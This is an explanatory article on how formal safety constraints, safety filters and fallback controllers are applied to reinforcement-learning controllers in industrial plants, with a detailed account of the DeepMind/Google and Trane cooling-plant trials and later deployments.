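# Formal safety constraints on learned controllers in factories and warehouses

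## What a formal safety constraint is and how it is put on a learned controller

A formal safety constraint is a limit on a machine or an industrial process that a computer can check, such as "the level in this tank stays at or below 4 metres". Engineers have built such limits into factories for decades, mostly around controllers whose rules they wrote themselves. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour, or its model of the plant, from training on data. Companies now use learned controllers on cooling plants, a distillation column and robots that share a building with people. Many of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as one that rises as energy use falls. Nobody can tell from inspecting a trained neural network what it will do in a situation missing from its training data, so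 safety depends more on the limits around it.

How much protection a limit gives depends on where the controller sits in the plant, what the limit applies to, and how the software enforces it.

### The layers of an industrial control system

The bottom layer consists of the equipment, which is the pumps, valves, burners and compressors, and the sensors that measure them. The feedback loops are the layer directly above. Each loop compares a measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a device to reduce the difference, called the error. For example, a loop might open a steam valve further when a vessel is cooler than its setpoint. Most loops use proportional-integral-derivative control, a simple formula that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The loops often run on a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer.

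The next layer up is the optimiser, which chooses the setpoints and which machines run. It may be a list of rules, a numerical optimisation or a learned controller. The human operator above the optimiser watches the plant on screens, changes targets and can switch the optimiser off.

Interlocks are separate from this stack. An interlock is a simple independent function that forces equipment into a safe state, such as stopped or depressurised, when a measurement crosses a limit. A typical interlock is a float switch near the top of a tank that closes the inlet valve whatever the control computer commands. Engineers give an interlock its own sensor where they can, so that one fault does not disable both the control and the protection. Functional safety, a separate engineering discipline, sets limits on how often an interlock may fail.

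A learned controller usually sits in the optimiser's layer and sends setpoints to the feedback loops below. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) recommend this position for plants that engineers already understand well, because proven feedback loops keep the process stable while the learned controller optimises cost. If the controller outputs a bad setpoint, the loops still move the process towards it in their usual way.

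*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at the ETA Research Factory, a test site for industrial energy systems. Two combined heat and power units and a boiler supply hot water for production and for the building, and a tank stores heat for later use. Every 180 seconds, the learned controller chooses "off" or one of two temperature setpoints for each of the three heat sources, and charge, idle or discharge for the tank, which gives 81 possible combinations. Its choices overwrite those of an older rule-based supervisor on the programmable logic controller, while the local loops still sequence the pumps and valves and hold temperatures.

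The rule-based supervisor takes over again if the temperature in the middle of a second tank, the buffer, leaves its permitted band (45 to 85 °C while the factory is producing). The learned controller resumes once the temperature returns to the band. The supervisor is a fallback controller, the conventional controller that takes over when the learned one is off or rejected. A fallback is weaker than an interlock because it keeps the plant running under other rules, and this one acts only after the temperature has crossed the limit.

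### Kinds of constraint

For example, a controller might set the inflow to a tank with a floor area of 2 m² and a steady outflow of 1 m³ a minute. An action constraint limits what the controller may command, such as "inflow between 0 and 3 m³ a minute". Software can check each command against those two numbers before sending it, without a model of the tank. A state constraint limits what the plant may do as a result, such as "level at most 4 m". The controller doesn't command the level directly, so to enforce this limit the software has to predict how each inflow will change the level.

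*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for the cooling of two large buildings. The controller can guarantee limits on its own commands, but limits on future sensor readings require a prediction model. Engineers can sometimes replace a limit that requires prediction with a limit on commands. At the ETA factory, the manufacturer of the heat and power units wants them to run for at least three hours on average between stops to reduce wear. The engineers made the "off" command unavailable until a unit has run for three hours, which requires only a clock and no prediction of wear.

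Constraints also differ in how strictly they hold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven versions. A loose version limits the expected total, for instance "on average, at most one minute a day above 4 m". A controller satisfies that limit even if it keeps the level down for 99 days and then lets it stay above 4 m for 100 minutes on the hundredth, flooding the floor. A tighter version bounds the probability of any breach during a run. The strictest requires the limit to hold at every step with probability one.

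Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one breach is never larger than the expected number of steps in breach. A budget of 0.01 expected steps in breach per run therefore also caps the chance of any breach at 1%, while a budget of one step or more does not limit that chance. A limit on the average can enforce a stricter limit on the chance of a breach, but only if the budget is far smaller than engineers would choose if they thought of it as an allowance.

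Bloor and colleagues call limits that hold on average "statistical safety" and limits that hold at every step "hard safety", and they judge averages "typically insufficient" for most engineering systems. They say process plants usually need hard safety both while the controller is learning and afterwards. A limit that holds at every step of the control computer can still be broken between steps. With an inflow of 2 m³ a minute, the tank's level rises half a metre a minute. If its controller decided every 180 seconds, as the one at the ETA factory does, the level would rise 1.5 m between decisions. That interval is short enough for large bodies of hot water, which change slowly, but the tank would need a faster check at a lower level of the control system.

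### Four ways to impose a constraint

**An expected-cost budget.** Reinforcement learning most often handles safety during training. Besides the reward, the engineer defines a cost, say 1 for each minute above 4 m and 0 otherwise. Training then searches for the controller that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, d is the budget, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. A common way to solve the problem is to put a price λ on cost and subtract λ times the overspend from the reward. The training software raises λ while the controller exceeds its budget and lowers it, never below zero, when there is slack.

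Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had in mind cases such as a robot arm that learns to assemble a product in a factory with people nearby. They tested their algorithm on simulated walking robots. It was the first general-purpose method of its type to come with a bound on violations throughout training. After any update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

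where δ caps how much one update may change the controller's behaviour, and ε is the largest effect, over all states, of the new choice of actions on expected cost. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the second term comes to about 1,400 ε. The bound is a real theorem and a loose one. It also concerns an average, and once training ends nothing in this method examines individual commands.

**Discarding candidates.** Other methods check commands while the plant is running. Luo and colleagues generate about 100,000 candidate actions at each decision, all of them within the action constraints. A group of neural networks, trained on the plant's own records, predicts for every candidate the energy use and the most extreme value that each limited sensor will reach over a set period. For an upper limit u, a candidate survives only if

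μ + α · σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the networks' predictions, σ is their spread, and α sets the caution. Suppose the networks predict that some inflow will bring the tank to 3.9 m at its highest, with a spread of 0.08 m. With α = 2 the test value is 4.06 m, and the software discards that inflow. Among the survivors it normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty, and occasionally tries a less certain one to gather data. If no candidate survives, control goes back to the building's ordinary rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

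The weak point is σ, which measures disagreement among networks that all learned from the same records. In a situation missing from those records, the networks may well make similar wrong predictions. Luo and colleagues claim only that the limits hold if the prediction model is correct. They had looked at using penalties in the reward instead, but found it very hard to put a number on how bad each breach is. They considered a strict guarantee about future sensor readings impossible.

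**Model predictive control.** This method repeatedly optimises a whole sequence of future actions under explicit limits. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, describe the cycle: plan over a set period ahead, carry out only the first action, take new measurements, plan again. In symbols, with xₖ for the state of the plant and uₖ for the action at step k, the software solves

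minimise Σ cost(xₖ, uₖ) subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with every xₖ and uₖ inside its limits

where f is the model of the plant. If the tank stands at 3.5 m and the software plans in one-minute steps, an inflow of 2 m³ for the first minute and 1 m³ a minute from then on is a legal plan. The level arrives at exactly 4 m and stays there, with no margin at all unless the engineer has added one.

Model predictive control has long dominated in process plants with many interacting limits (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025, *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*). It depends on accurate models that are expensive to maintain. Traditionally, engineers write the model themselves, and the controller involves no learning. Learning is involved when the model f comes from data, or when a learned controller sets the production schedule and a predictive controller underneath enforces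 the limits. Bloor and colleagues describe both arrangements.

**A safety filter with a barrier function.** A safety filter sits between a controller and the plant, checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to a breach of the safety constraint. It needs only the proposed action from the controller, so engineers can add it to a neural network without analysing the network.

One common filter relies on a barrier function h, a quantity that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative beyond. The rule is that h may fall only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

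dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The rule permits fast movement towards the edge when the system is far from it, and no further approach at the edge itself, where h is zero. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter selects the one closest to the controller's original command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives this standard form and its guarantee that a system that starts in the safe region stays there, provided that in every state at least one available command satisfies the rule. The idea took this form about a decade ago, when *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proved the corresponding result for a related kind of barrier function. An ordinary computer can solve the optimisation problem named in that title, a quadratic program, very quickly.

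For the tank, let h be the headroom, 4 m minus the level. At a level of 3.5 m, h is 0.5 m. The level rises at (inflow − 1) / 2 metres a minute, because the outflow is 1 m³ a minute and the area is 2 m², and the headroom shrinks at the same rate. Let α be 0.2, so that the headroom may shrink by at most 20% a minute. Then

(inflow − 1) / 2 ≤ 0.2 × 0.5, which gives inflow ≤ 1 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.2 m³/min

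If the learned controller outputs 1.1, the filter passes it unchanged. If it outputs 2, the filter sends 1.2. After a minute at 1.2, the level is 3.6 m, the headroom is 0.4 m, and the ceiling on the inflow drops to 1.16. A minute later the level is 3.68 m. It approaches 4 m but never reaches it. If the level starts at 4.1 m, h is negative, the ceiling becomes 0.96, and the tank drains back towards the limit.

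Choosing α means deciding how cautious the filter should be. With α at 1, the filter would allow an inflow of 2 m³ a minute at the same level, so the tank could approach its limit much faster. A small α reduces production because it slows the plant down while the tank still has plenty of room.

The tank is an easy case because the command directly affects how fast the headroom changes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that the simple filter needs this property. A vehicle lacks it if the limit is on its position but the command sets its acceleration. At 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, the vehicle needs 2 m to stop, so a filter based on position alone would intervene too late. Engineers then use more elaborate barrier functions that include speed.

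A filter that picks the nearest permitted command tends to pick one exactly on the boundary of the permitted set, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that small computational errors can make such a command unsafe. It suggests aiming some distance inside the boundary. In its benchmarks, replacing an unsafe action with another verified one worked better than moving to the nearest safe action or ruling out unsafe actions in advance.

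Some software corrects commands but is not a safety filter in this sense. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a reactor's past data to score every command, and used it to nudge the controller's output towards better scores. The correction improved control of a simulated polymer reactor. It needs no explicit limits, which its designers count as an advantage, but this also leaves a computer with no stated limit to check.

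### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee about a plant's state assumes that the model is correct, the measurements are accurate, the actuator carries out its commands, a safe action exists, and staying within the limit prevents the harm. If any of these assumptions is false, a tank can overflow even when the software runs exactly as written.

The guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. If the tank's outlet is partly blocked, the outflow might be 0.9 m³ a minute while the filter's formula still contains 1. If the controller keeps requesting as much inflow as the filter allows, the level passes 4 m and settles at 4.25 m, where the maximum allowed inflow equals the true outflow. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the safe region. The original guarantee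 can be recovered if the model's maximum error is known. An engineer who knew that the outflow in the formula was wrong by at most 0.1 m³ a minute could keep the level from passing 4 m by setting the filter's limit at 3.75 m.

That is often the hard part. Even after calibration against real data, the simulation of the ETA heating network differed from measured electrical energy by 6% and from measured gas energy by 5% over two days. Several calibrated values were at the limits of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues took as a sign of unresolved errors in the model or the measurements. Plants also change after calibration, as equipment wears and owners add new units.

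Each formula above takes the level as given, so even with a correct model, a gauge that reads low makes the headroom look larger than it is. There can also be too few sensors, even if each one is accurate. Each storage tank at the ETA factory has three thermometers, which cannot show accurately how much heat the tank holds because hot water forms layers. Lademann and colleagues add that most industrial sites measure less than the ETA factory does.

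The actuator may fail to carry out a command because a valve sticks or because another protective layer intervenes. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on, the building management system runs its own safety checks and can alter a command before passing it to the equipment. If it does, the learned controller has predicted the effect of an action that never took place. According to Lademann and colleagues, manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work, so the engineer who builds the model may not know when to expect such changes.

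There may also be no safe action. If the tank's inlet valve cannot reduce the flow below 1.3 m³ a minute, no command meets the ceiling of 1.2, and the filter's optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety limits and actuator limits. For plants with linear equations, it derives tests that an engineer can run in advance to find the region in which the filter always has a solution. Outside such a region, the usual remedy is to hand over to the fallback controller, but the fallback has the same valve and starts from the same tank level, so handing over does not by itself make a safe action available.

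Finally, the limit has to cover the harm it is meant to prevent. At the ETA factory, the water in the middle of the buffer tank may be anywhere from 45 to 85 °C, but production needs water at 70 °C from the top. The plant can therefore stay within its safety limits for hours while delivering water too cool to use. The designers knew this and penalized the shortfall in the reward, so the controller can trade it off against the price of electricity. A shortfall does not trigger the fallback, as leaving the permitted band would.

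### How often learned controllers reach a real plant

There is little evidence on how well these assumptions hold in practice, because most of the research has been tested only in simulation. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 2,892 papers on model predictive control and reinforcement learning for heating and cooling buildings. Only 4% reported tests in real buildings, and 16 papers reported such tests with reinforcement learning. Paz Ramos and Busboom reviewed 62 studies of reinforcement learning in chemicals, steel, food and similar industries, and found that most had been validated only in simulation.

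*Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Automation* (2025) gives a higher figure, 22% of 672 articles, but it counts pilot projects and covers robotics and maintenance as well as process control. None of these counts includes plants whose owners publish nothing. A controller that is moved from simulation to a real plant may stay within its limits but perform worse than expected. The one at the ETA factory ran stably on the real heating network but performed markedly worse than it had in simulation.

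## Cooling plants run by reinforcement learning: Google DeepMind and Trane

Cooling plants provide some of the fullest public records of learned controllers working under written limits. In a large plant, chilled water circulates through the building and picks up heat. Refrigeration machines called chillers transfer that heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. The settings interact. If the towers work harder, the water in the second loop gets colder and the chillers need less power. The best balance depends on the weather and the heat load, and the fixed rules that run most plants only approximate it.

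### Direct control of Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who decided whether to apply them. The operators learned from it but asked for the same savings without the effort of carrying out the recommendations by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which controls the cooling plant directly. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the best permitted combination to the site.

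Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before sending anything, the software discards low-confidence actions and checks the chosen action against limits the operators defined. The local control system then checks it again against its own list of limits. The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication, and a monitor watches for breaches of the safety constraints. After a breach, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. The site's conventional rules serve as a fallback controller, and the operators can override the learned controller at any time.

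The second check doesn't depend on the neural networks, so it can stop a bad command even if their predictions are wrong. Limits on future temperatures are harder to enforce this way. Unless the local system also has a predictive model, it can check only the command, and the monitor reacts only after the limit has been breached. A measure outside the list of eight therefore has some value. Google restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than the plant could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings.

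The energy savings per unit of cooling were still large, growing over nine months from 12% to about 30% compared with the plants' performance before the system took control. Some of the settings surprised the staff. Gao told Trellis, in *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, that the system had reduced water flow in places where conventional practice was to increase it. During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, operators at one site found its changes counterintuitive until they looked more closely, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). Such surprises complicate the human override, because operators have to work out whether an odd setting is an improvement or a mistake. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often operators or the automatic failover took control back.

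There is some dispute about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that the controller was not model-predictive. Google did have a separate model-predictive system, which Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) described in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*. It used a model learned from data to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor. But Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own method reinforcement learning and say that its core is similar to the algorithm that Gamble and Gao described.

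### The controller in the Trane trials

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of cooling equipment and building management systems, to try the method outside Google. They tested the new controller, BCOOLER, at a university, where a single plant cooled several buildings, and in a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites were harder to control than a data centre, where the heat load is fairly steady, because demand varied with the number of people inside. BCOOLER also had to coordinate several chillers, which greatly increased the number of possible actions and limits.

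BCOOLER repeated the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. Engineers had picked these from 176 available ones.
2. It generated candidate actions. In one of the facilities each action had 12 parts, among them a temperature setpoint for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52 °F, or about 4 and 11 °C), the number of cooling towers and the flow of water to them. Even a coarse grid of all combinations would contain around 10 million actions. The software built each action one part at a time and dropped values that broke an action constraint before adding the next part, which left about 100,000.
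3. Ten neural networks, identical in design but trained from different random starting points, predicted energy use and the 24 limited readings for each candidate over the next 15 minutes.
4. It rejected candidates by the test μ + α · σ ≤ u, reversed for lower limits.
5. In 95% of cycles it chose the survivor with the best energy score. In the other 5% it picked at random, favouring candidates that looked efficient but about which the networks disagreed.

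BCOOLER made the random choices in the last step from the same surviving candidates, so it never explored an action that its test had rejected. The test was not very cautious, because α, the multiplier on the spread, was set to 1. If the spread were an accurate standard error and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate exactly at the edge of the test would still breach the limit about one time in six.

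The networks also predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller needed to predict whether the rest could meet demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore set the number of running chillers with rules based on engineering knowledge and past data, and let the learned part of the controller choose everything else. The trial did not include the order in which chillers start, which the plant changes only every few weeks. A related project, *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead trains separate agents for actions with different time scales.

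An early fault in the networks could have made the rejection test useless. The old controller, a set of rules called the sequence of operations, always took the same action in the same conditions. Networks trained on its records could therefore predict the plant's behavior well from the weather and the load alone, and they learned to ignore the action. Such a network predicts the same highest temperature for every candidate action, so the test rejects all of them or none. The usual measure of prediction error was low, so it did not reveal the problem.

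The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (700 kW of heat), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. The team turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and used the combined score as the main criterion for deploying a new model. To pass more tests, they reduced the number of inputs and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own days in control, although the old controller had left about ten times as much data. They retrained the networks daily, but each day in control added only about 300 examples because readings came every five minutes.

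### Three months of alternating days

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both operated under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller's decisions. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within the same group.

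BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. Engineers had tuned those rules while preparing the buildings for the trial, which made the comparison more demanding. Much of the gain came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when most of the equipment runs near full capacity and the controller has few choices. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites a similar pattern from a tropical data centre, where a learned controller saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load.

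These percentages can't be compared with Google's 30%, which used the plants' own past performance as its baseline. Baselines differ in this way throughout the field. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, found that the savings claimed for different families of methods overlap almost completely, and concluded that nobody can yet rank the methods. Alternating days at the same plant is a much better design than most, but the trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so they are weaker evidence of performance at the height of summer.

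### Getting the limits out of people's heads

Before the trials, the team, Trane and the facility managers had to write down what the controller must not do, which produced 59 action constraints and 24 state constraints. The managers had never stated limits in this form. They could easily say whether something was wrong with a particular situation, but it was far harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance, precisely enough for a computer. Luo and colleagues describe the work as slow and prone to error.

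Some limits were simple, such as "this chiller's setpoint is at most 42 °F". Others moved with conditions. One of the state constraints, with its symbols renamed, was

t ≤ min(cap, 3 + max(cold, min(warm, warm + (cold − warm) · (o − low) / (high − low))))

where t is a temperature in the plant, o is another measurement, and the other names stand for further measurements or values that the manager could change. As o rises from "low" to "high", the central part of the formula slides from "warm" down to "cold". The limit is 3 degrees above that, and never above the cap.

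In a hypothetical example, o is the outdoor temperature, "low" and "high" are 60 and 80 °F, "warm" and "cold" are 48 and 42 °F, and the cap is 50 °F. The water may reach 48 °F on a 70 °F day, but only 45 °F on an 80 °F day. If someone swaps the values for "warm" and "cold", the formula still runs without an error message, but the limit becomes 50 °F in all weather, which is 5 degrees too loose on the hottest days. This shows why a manager may find it hard to check a limit that a computer can check.

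Once BCOOLER was running, some constraints on the list turned out to conflict. In some cycles the software rejected every candidate. Sometimes the action constraints alone ruled out every candidate, because managers had chosen their values separately and the values interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. For example, one rule might require at least 1,500 gallons of water a minute for each running chiller, another might cap each pump at 1,800, and a third might allow only one pump at night. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but with two chillers running at night, the plant needs 3,000 gallons a minute and can pump only 1,800, and the two-hour rule may forbid switching a chiller off.

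Resolving such a conflict requires loosening at least one rule. The team traced each empty set to the conflicting rules, then worked out with Trane and the manager which of those rules the plant needed.

The team found a second type of error by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane relaxed those limits. The team also changed some state constraints that were so tight that both controllers broke them.

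It was reasonable to treat the old controller's behaviour as evidence, because a new rule against something a plant has done for years without trouble is probably wrong. But fixed rules may produce a certain condition only occasionally, by chance, while an optimiser produces it whenever that saves energy and may hold it for hours. Years of occasional operation in that condition are therefore weak evidence about wear or comfort under constant use.

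The errors the team describes also all involved limits that were too strict. Such errors are easy to notice because the controller either has no allowed action or uses more energy. A missing limit causes neither problem. The controller takes actions that the limit would have ruled out, and people find out if a manager objects or a machine is damaged. The trials had some protection against this, because staff regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the old controller's and could switch BCOOLER off if they disliked what they saw.

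*LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated test problems for liquid-cooled data centres, recommends a path to live control that would catch some of these errors earlier. Engineers develop the controller and its safety limits in simulation, test it with real control hardware, and then run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its decisions are only logged. If the controller has no allowed action in shadow mode, the plant is unaffected. An overly strict limit would also show up there, through the same comparison with the existing controller. Shadow mode is less useful for finding a missing limit, because the plant never carries out the controller's decisions.

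### Why neither penalties nor guarantees

For the 24 state constraints, Luo and colleagues ruled out both penalties in the reward and hard guarantees.

To set penalties for breaches, a manager would have to say how many kilowatt-hours of savings would justify water one degree too warm for ten minutes, and do the same for the other 23 limits. The managers accepted that small breaches would happen, but it was very hard to get these numbers from them. Penalties would also have required careful balancing during training. BCOOLER's search avoided that because it did not use the energy prediction to decide whether an action was allowed.

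*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian university, tried to avoid the problem of setting numerical weights by having experts rank the most important constraints by seriousness. During training, the controller receives a large negative reward until it meets each of these constraints in turn, and energy use counts only after that. Experts can probably rank constraints more easily than they can assign weights to them. The less important constraints, such as the one on frequent switching, still need numerical weights, and a large penalty during training does not by itself block a bad command later.

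A hard guarantee on future readings failed for a different reason. The weather is partly random, and an action can affect the plant long after the controller has taken it, so no prediction can reliably rule out every breach. Luo and colleagues still relied on the predictions, and added hand-written rules and manual adjustments where the predictions were too weak.

### Sensors that drifted, stuck or used other units

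Correct predictions depended on the sensors, and the trials showed directly how sensors change. All the chillers fed one common pipe. When only one chiller was running, the thermometers at its outlet and in the pipe measured nearly the same water, so their readings should have matched. Instead, the readings drifted apart over time, then jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller thermometers.

The jump is a problem for a learned controller, as is the drift, because much of the controller's training data then describes instruments that no longer behave the same way. The plant itself also changed. Mineral scale and dirt reduced the chillers' performance over months or years, and cleaning restored it at once. During the trials, engineers also made several revisions to the software that turned BCOOLER's decisions into equipment commands.

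The records also contained cruder faults: missing data, sensors that gave physically impossible values, and sensors stuck on one reading. Some sensors reported in different units from the constants in their limits. For example, an upper limit of 45, meant in Fahrenheit, has no effect on chilled water if the thermometer reports Celsius, because water at 50 °F reads as 10. In a formula like the one above, a faulty sensor can corrupt the limit as well as the reading being checked.

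Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, and the software filled short gaps in the data with recent values. Engineers found other faults only when they watched BCOOLER closely or investigated why the plant had stopped using it. The team turned the faults from the first building into a checklist, which made the second much quicker to prepare.

BCOOLER learned to compensate for one calibration error without anyone programming it to. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, as measured by a master thermometer. Each chiller regulated itself with its own thermometer, and in one case that thermometer read 2 °F higher than the master. When set to 45 °F, that chiller cooled the water to 43 °F on the master thermometer, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading to 45 °F.

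Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement the controller discovered, and it did improve energy use. It also shows that the controller had learned to keep the master thermometer's reading within the limit. If the chiller's thermometer was the faulty one, the water really was at 45 °F, but if the master was reading 2 degrees low, the water was at 47 °F and over the limit. BCOOLER would have learned the same setting in either case, because the data it learned the offset from do not distinguish the two.

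The networks could also keep correcting for the error after it was fixed, because they retrained every day on all the data so far, most of which would still contain the old offset. After a technician repairs the chiller's thermometer, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water at 47 °F. A margin between the limit and the operating point usually protects against this, but an optimiser that has learned to bring the reading to exactly 45 °F has used up that margin.

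### When the old controller took over

The old controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations were ignored until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if a limit was breached by more than a set tolerance, or if BCOOLER failed to produce any action because of a software fault or a conflict among the limits. The DeepMind and Google team and Trane could each also disable BCOOLER if its recommendations made them uneasy, but only Trane could turn it on again.

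The set tolerance built the managers' acceptance of small breaches into the system after all. They only had to say how large a breach was too large, which was closer to the judgement they were used to making than assigning a penalty to a breach.

When a conflict left BCOOLER with no action permitted by its 83 written limits, control passed back to the old controller, which followed its own rules and sometimes broke those limits. This was sensible for comfort cooling, because a conflict usually meant that the list of limits was wrong, and the old rules had run the building for a long time. It would be a poor design for a plant in which the limits were right and the situation was dangerous. Such a plant needs an interlock that does not depend on either controller.

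### What "satisfied the constraints" meant

Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER kept the occupants as comfortable as before by respecting the managers' constraints. More exactly, they report that it satisfied the state constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The list of constraints changed during the trials.

Changing a limit partway through a trial can change the compliance rate even if the plant behaves as before. If the limit is 45 °F for the first six weeks and 46 °F for the rest, water at 45.5 °F is a breach at first but complies later. An average over the whole trial then mixes two standards, and the compliance rate can rise because the limit was loosened.

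The comparison with the old controller is more reliable. The two ran on alternate days, so an edit in the middle of the trial affected both scores at about the same time. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that, when measured by the same standard, the learned controller broke the limits about as often as the rules it replaced.

Relaxing a limit can, however, bias the energy comparison in BCOOLER's favor. It gives new options to BCOOLER, which searches for savings right up to the limit, but none to the old controller, which did not use the list of limits. BCOOLER's savings grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest better models, software fixes and the weather as possible reasons, and the relaxed limits may well be another. They could not test the effect of any single change, because each test would have required running two versions side by side for weeks.

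None of this makes the edits improper. Trane and the managers took part in them, and the original list was a first attempt to write down what the managers wanted. When it forbade something the managers accepted, the list was wrong. Their judgement was the real standard, and the written constraints were an approximation that improved with use. But an outsider cannot verify that judgement, so to make the claim checkable, a trial would have to record every version of the list, with the date and reason for each change, and score all the data against both the first and last versions.

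Meta's data centres had fixed limits before they had a learned controller. The servers tolerate air between 65 and 85 °F (18 and 30 °C) and relative humidity between 13 and 80%. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller, trained in a physical simulation of the building, that has set the airflow in one region since 2021. It cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. This claim is easier to interpret than BCOOLER's, partly because the task is simpler, since the controller chooses one setpoint and other loops control temperature and humidity.

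### The approach since 2022

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes the two Trane trials as field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. Published tests on real equipment are still uncommon. Of 28 studies of data-centre control that Ullah and colleagues examined, 18 used only simulation and five were tested on physical hardware or at a production site. One of the stronger results comes from China, where Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on existing records and ran it for 2,000 hours in a working data centre (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). It saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy, and they report no violation of any safety or operating constraint.

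*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as still at an early stage. That is fair to the research literature, but the companies' own statements suggest wider use. In Google's podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, recorded in 2025, Pellerzi, a senior engineer at the company, says that machine learning has helped to run its cooling plants for several years. He recalls savings of 15 to 40%, and describes the system turning chillers down based on the weather expected two hours later. Meta said in 2024 that it was extending its controller to its existing data centres.

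Trane has continued with learned control in other forms. ESG Today's *Trane Launches AI Lab to Advance Building Energy Management and Sustainability Solutions* reports that Trane bought BrainBox AI, a developer of building-control software, in 2025. Trane launched a product named AI Control that September. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) announced plans to extend Trane's technology to grocery warehouses at more than 30 American sites.

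The company's newest research moves back towards explicit limits. In August 2026, Trane Technologies announced a model predictive controller for buildings. Its model is a neural network that learns how quickly temperatures change, and the user can set constraints for each building, such as a comfort range or how often equipment may switch on and off. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid building and maintaining a detailed physical model of every site, but learning a model from data also removes much of that work. Early tests showed savings of up to 19%, and field trials are next. It is still difficult to find out what the limits should be, since a predictive controller needs the same list from the same managers.

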